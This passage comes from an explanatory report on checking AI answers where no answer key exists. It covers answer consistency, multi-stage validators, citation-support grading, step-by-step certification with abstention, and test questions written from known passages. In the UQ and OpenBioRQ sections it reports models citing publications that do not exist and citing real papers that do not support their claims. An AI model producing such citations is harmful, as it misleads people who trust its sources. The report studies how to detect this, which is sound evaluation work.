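Of the wrong answers, 60% were consistent, compared with 90% of all answers. A check that could not detect errors would have let through 90% of the wrong answers. Keeping only the consistent answers cuts the error rate by about a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%, but it also withholds one answer in ten, and two-thirds of those were right.

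Asking the model more often would not remove many of the remaining errors. In 77.7% of the consistent wrong cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. The true figure may be higher, because about 96% of these cases had a perfect consistency score, which the formula gives only when all the answers are identical.

A second model catches fewer errors than it would if the two models erred independently. Both models were consistently wrong on 159 of the 4,264 observations they had in common, 3.5 times the roughly 45 that Zhang and colleagues calculate independent errors would have produced. This comparison probably understates the problem, because the 45 seems to be the expected number of shared errors of any kind, and the models shared 282 of those, about six times as many. Both models are more likely to fail on a hard question, which must explain part of the overlap, but an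 error that both models make goes unnoticed whatever its cause.

FinQA is the closest of the four collections to retrieval-augmented answering, because the model works from supplied tables. It also had the largest share of consistent errors, 271 of 327 (83%), compared with 48% on the easier analyst exam. Mistakes in the answer key could inflate this figure, since a correct answer that never changes would then count as a consistent error.

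A pass shows only that the answer does not depend on the wording of the question. A system that relies on the 2019 guidebook will put the Eiffel Tower at 324 metres however the question is phrased. Consistency is more useful for choosing which answers an expert should check. An expert who checked only the inconsistent tenth of the finance answers would have seen 40% of the errors. Zhang and colleagues advise using a small labelled sample to measure how many errors get past the filter before relying on it in a new field.

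Agreement between graders has the same weakness. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) used several models to score attempts at 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, and states in its limitations section that agreement between the models does not show how often they are wrong.

### Ruling out wrong answers

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, set a more modest goal, which is to reject as many wrong answers as possible before people look at the rest. They collected 500 questions that had gone without any answer for at least two years on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Most are about mathematics and science, but some ask for the title of a half-remembered science-fiction story. The filter that screens the answers, which they call a validator, has three stages:

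1. A model reads the answer, infers what question it responds to, and compares that with the real question.
2. It looks for factual, arithmetic and logical errors.
3. It judges whether the answer is correct and complete.

Each stage runs three times, and a single negative verdict rejects the answer.

Nobody can measure a validator's accuracy on unsolved questions, so Nie and colleagues tuned theirs on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test whose correct answers are known but were not shown to the validators. Their percentages imply that 65 of the 500 answers were right. When they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet whether each answer was correct, it accepted 445, of which 59 were right. That is 13.3% of the accepted answers, compared with 13.0% of all answers, so its verdicts barely helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

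The best validator, which required both Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 to pass an answer at every stage, judged 85.4% of the answers correctly. Rejecting every answer would have been correct 87% of the time. The validator was still useful because 16 of the 40 answers it passed were right (40%), compared with 13% of all the answers. However, it rejected 49 of the 65 right answers.

The share of passed answers that are right is called precision, and it depends heavily on how good the answers were to begin with:

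precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of all answers that are right, s the share of right answers that pass and f the share of wrong answers that pass. For the best validator, s is 0.246 and f is 0.055. On harder questions, where perhaps only 3% of answers are right, the same validator would have a precision of about 12% instead of 40%.

At least one model's answer passed the three-stage validator on 144 of the 500 unsolved questions. Reviewers, including some of the people who had asked the questions, examined answers to 91 of these and accepted answers to ten, or 11%. The share may be higher among the other 53, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right, and the reviewers probably settled the wrong ones first. Many of the rejected answers cited publications that do not exist. The validator could not search the web and missed them.

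A pass therefore means the answer addresses the question and the validator found no fault in it. It also should not be used to decide which of two systems is better. When Nie and colleagues ranked five models with six validators of differing strength, four of the five models came first under at least one validator.

UQ's public page, *About Unsolved Questions*, still lists ten resolved questions, the same number as in the paper. GPT-5 has the most answers that passed the validator, 88, but humans have confirmed none of them. Review is clearly part of the bottleneck, since UQ still marks an answer that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in August 2025 as needing human verification. All nine models on the page date from 2025, so the count is weak evidence of what current AI can do. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), ten of the 49 open problems in another collection, FrontierMath, had been solved by autumn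 2026, five of them by AI alone.

People can sometimes recognise an answer that they could not find. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes how GPT-5.4 Pro settled a conjecture that the mathematician Will Brian had published with a colleague in 2019 and had tried and failed several times to resolve. Brian now plans to write up the solution. Mathematics suits this kind of checking unusually well because a proof, unlike an answer about the long-term effects of a drug, contains everything a specialist needs to check it.

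Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, suggest giving a model the unsolved question and a proposed solution, then having it try closely related questions with known answers. The model's average accuracy on those questions is the solution's score. In one example, a solution counted the wrong kind of mathematical object and got 170 instead of 11,504. The same mistake would also give a wrong answer in a neighbouring case. When GPT-OSS 120B scored solutions this way, its top choice was right 76.3% of the time, compared with 67.2% when it graded them directly. A high score is decent evidence that a solution is right, because it shows that the solution's method works on related questions. But experts have to write those questions, at about $600 for each problem with its variants and solutions, and the test covered only mathematics.

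### Checking the sources instead of the truth

For many questions, an author can at least check whether the cited sources support the answer. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) collected 12,553 open biomedical questions, such as whether drugs that improve the brain's waste clearance could slow Alzheimer's disease. Three models answered them with access to databases of papers and clinical trials.

Only 0.7% of the 4,863 citations pointed to a record that does not exist. But when GLM-5.1 compared the claims with the titles and abstracts of the cited works, it classified 15.9% of the real citations as not supporting the claim. Claude Opus 4.7 classified 10.6% that way. In one case, a model gave a roughly correct figure for the effectiveness of a COVID-19 vaccine but linked to an eye study that never mentions vaccines. This answer would have passed both a test of whether the claim is true and a test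 of whether the cited paper exists.

The rates also depend on how partial support is counted. GLM-5.1 found full support for 37.4% of the citations and partial support for 46.7%. If partial support counts as failure, more than 60% of the citations are bad.

A person without medical training then checked 50 of the citations without seeing the graders' verdicts. The sample deliberately contained many disputed cases.

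| Grader | Citations it flagged | Also flagged by the person | Same verdict as the person | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 18 | 5 | 72% | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 5 | 86% | 0.51 |

The person flagged six in all. On a larger sample, the two graders agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.755. Jeong sees two possible explanations. The graders may be too strict about borderline support, or the non-expert may have accepted papers on the right topic that do not establish the specific claim. Only specialists could tell which, and none has checked the citations. An author without training in the field can spot obvious mismatches, such as the eye study, but cannot assume that having the sources makes support easy to verify.

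Jeong also graded whole answers with a checklist that a model had written for each question, listing facts to mention, uncertainties to admit, claims to back with evidence and errors to avoid. Fixing the checklist in advance raised the correlation between two graders from 0.35 to 0.82. This shows that the graders applied the same standard, but no biomedical expert has confirmed that the standard is right. GPT-5.5 "solved" 59.6% of the hardest questions, which means that its answers to them earned at least half the checklist's points, although the questions remain open.

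The criteria about evidence look particularly weak. GLM-5.1 met 17.1% of them when it could search and 19.3% when it could not, which suggests that citations recalled from memory scored about as well as those found by searching. Answers that met these criteria were also no less likely to cite the wrong paper.

Jeong had a model write the missing reference answers for 1,969 questions. Almost every citation in those answers was real, but in an audit of about 360, some 74% did not support the claim. A second grader from another company found nearly the same rate on a sample. The claims may often have been true, but anyone checking the reference answers by following their citations would have been misled most of the time.

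### Checking each step and declining when unsure

A grader can also examine the reasoning that leads to an answer. Suppose a system argues that a lease requires 30 days' notice, that the tenant posted the notice on 1 May, and that the lease therefore ended on 31 May. The conclusion depends on the assumption that the notice period starts on the day of posting. A reader can easily miss this assumption because it is unstated.

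Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, built a system that makes such assumptions explicit. One model answers the question, searching the web if necessary. Another rewrites the answer as a series of lists, each stating what has been established so far. Every change from one list to the next needs a justification, which can be a citation, a computation or a fact given in the question. Separate graders check each change and compare the first list with the question. If a step fails, the system discards petty objections and attempts a repair. If a limited number of attempts fail, it declines to certify the answer.

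In the lease example, the starting date would have to appear as a separate entry with its own justification. To test whether this helps, Saldivar and Slivinski planted one error in each of 95 arguments from 15 fields. The step-by-step graders caught 90, and the same model reading each argument as a whole caught 79. Most of the difference came from the 32 hidden assumptions, of which the step-by-step graders caught 29 and the whole-argument reading caught 20. The two methods did equally well on arithmetic errors, circular reasoning and misapplied theorems.

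A system that can decline to certify answers should be measured by coverage, the share of questions on which it certifies an answer, as well as precision. Otherwise, it could get a perfect score by certifying a single easy answer. On 185 questions from a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam, Theoria certified 105 answers, a coverage of 56.8%, and 96 of them matched the answer key, a precision of 91.4%. The first model had correctly answered 58 of the 80 questions Theoria declined, so a refusal to certify is weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

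Saldivar and Slivinski also report a precision of 100% when defensible answers that differ from the key count as correct. That seems too generous, because the verdicts of their own four-model panel supported the key on one of the nine disputed answers, supported Theoria on two and were not firm on the other six.

Saldivar and Slivinski also tried a much simpler method, which did about as well. They told Claude Opus to certify an answer only if it was highly confident and to abstain otherwise. It certified 148 answers, of which 134 were right. That is 38 more right answers and five more wrong ones than Theoria certified, so Opus alone is the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than 7.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Theoria's advantage is a record in which a person can challenge each step. The methods also made different mistakes. When Saldivar and Slivinski accepted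 only answers certified by at least two of Theoria, Opus and an OpenAI model, 102 of the 109 accepted answers (93.6%) were right.

The next table compares the checks for which right and wrong answers are known.

| Check | Right before the check | Answers passed | Right among those passed | Right among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, finance questions | 91% | 90% | 94% | 66% |
| Best UQ validator, exam questions | 13% | 8% | 40% | 11% |
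| Theoria, exam questions | 84% | 57% | 91% | 73% |
| Claude Opus free to abstain, same questions | 84% | 80% | 91% | about 56% |

Theoria's precision of 91% is far higher than the UQ validator's 40% mostly because Theoria started from much better answers. It certified 97 of the 155 questions that the first model had answered correctly (63%) and 8 of the 30 that it had answered wrongly (27%). If those rates held for a model that was right only 30% of the time, precision would be about 50%. Nobody knows how often a model is right on questions that nobody can answer, so a precision measured on an exam does not carry over to those questions.

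Checking each step separately misses some errors. If the system misreads "at most" as "at least" and no grader notices, every later step can still be sound. A word's meaning can also shift gradually without any one step looking wrong. Proof checkers such as Lean can verify the individual steps without a fallible grader, but someone still has to translate the question into formal language correctly, and few of the questions people ask a retrieval system can be translated at all.

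### Writing the question from a known passage

Someone writing a test question can make sure the correct answer is known by starting from the answer. They choose a passage they fully understand, write a question that the passage answers, and give the system only the question, so the system has to find the passage itself.

Suppose a hospital's documents contain this invented rule: "Discard opened vials after six hours. In the mobile clinic, discard them after four." The author asks: "A nurse opened a vial in the mobile clinic at 9.30. When does it have to be thrown away?" The author can work out the reference answer, 13.30, without medical training. An answer of 15.30 shows that the system found or applied only the general rule. The grader only has to compare two times, which a short program can do.

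The author can get two more tests from the same passage by editing a copy of the documents.

| What the documents contain | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Both sentences | 13.30 |
| Only the general rule | 15.30 |
| Neither sentence | The documents give no time limit |

The last version tests whether the system reports that it has no answer. If the system still replies 13.30, it has guessed, drawn on its training or found another copy of the rule. The author should therefore search for other copies first and check that the passage is current.

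A pass shows that the system found the right rule and applied it correctly, but not that four hours is medically safe. That is enough for a hospital that wants staff to follow its protocol. If the hospital wants sound medical advice, the test is reliable only to the extent that the protocol is medically sound.

Experts can do the same with much harder material. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions that had come up in their own mathematical research and so were less artificial than most exam questions. The researchers knew the answers but kept them encrypted for a short time so that no model could look them up.

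Even very hard questions with known answers do not stay hard for long. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes 100 research-level mathematics questions. The first models tested left 41 of them unsolved, but by September 2026 only one remained unsolved. An author who works from passages can at least write new questions with little effort, and a test of one organisation's documents can be useful without being as hard as research mathematics.

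The larger weakness is that these questions differ from the ones people ask. Nie and colleagues object to exam-style tests because the person who sets the question already knows the answer and does not need it. Someone writing questions from a passage tends to borrow its words, even when trying not to, which makes the search step easier. They also tend to favour clear passages over confusing ones. A nurse with a real question may use the wrong name for a drug, ask about a rule that does not exist, or need information from three documents that contradict one another. Scores on constructed questions are therefore likely to be too high, although a system that fails them is unlikely to answer real ones correctly.

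An author can narrow this gap by collecting real questions first and then looking for passages that settle them. Some questions will have no such passage. For example, a nurse might ask whether the vials are still usable after the clinic's refrigerator was off for 40 minutes, and the protocol may not mention power cuts. The author cannot write a reference answer to that from the documents, and a confident reply with a genuine citation might pass every check in this section. The author can still test whether the system states that the protocol does not cover the case and refers the nurse to a pharmacist.
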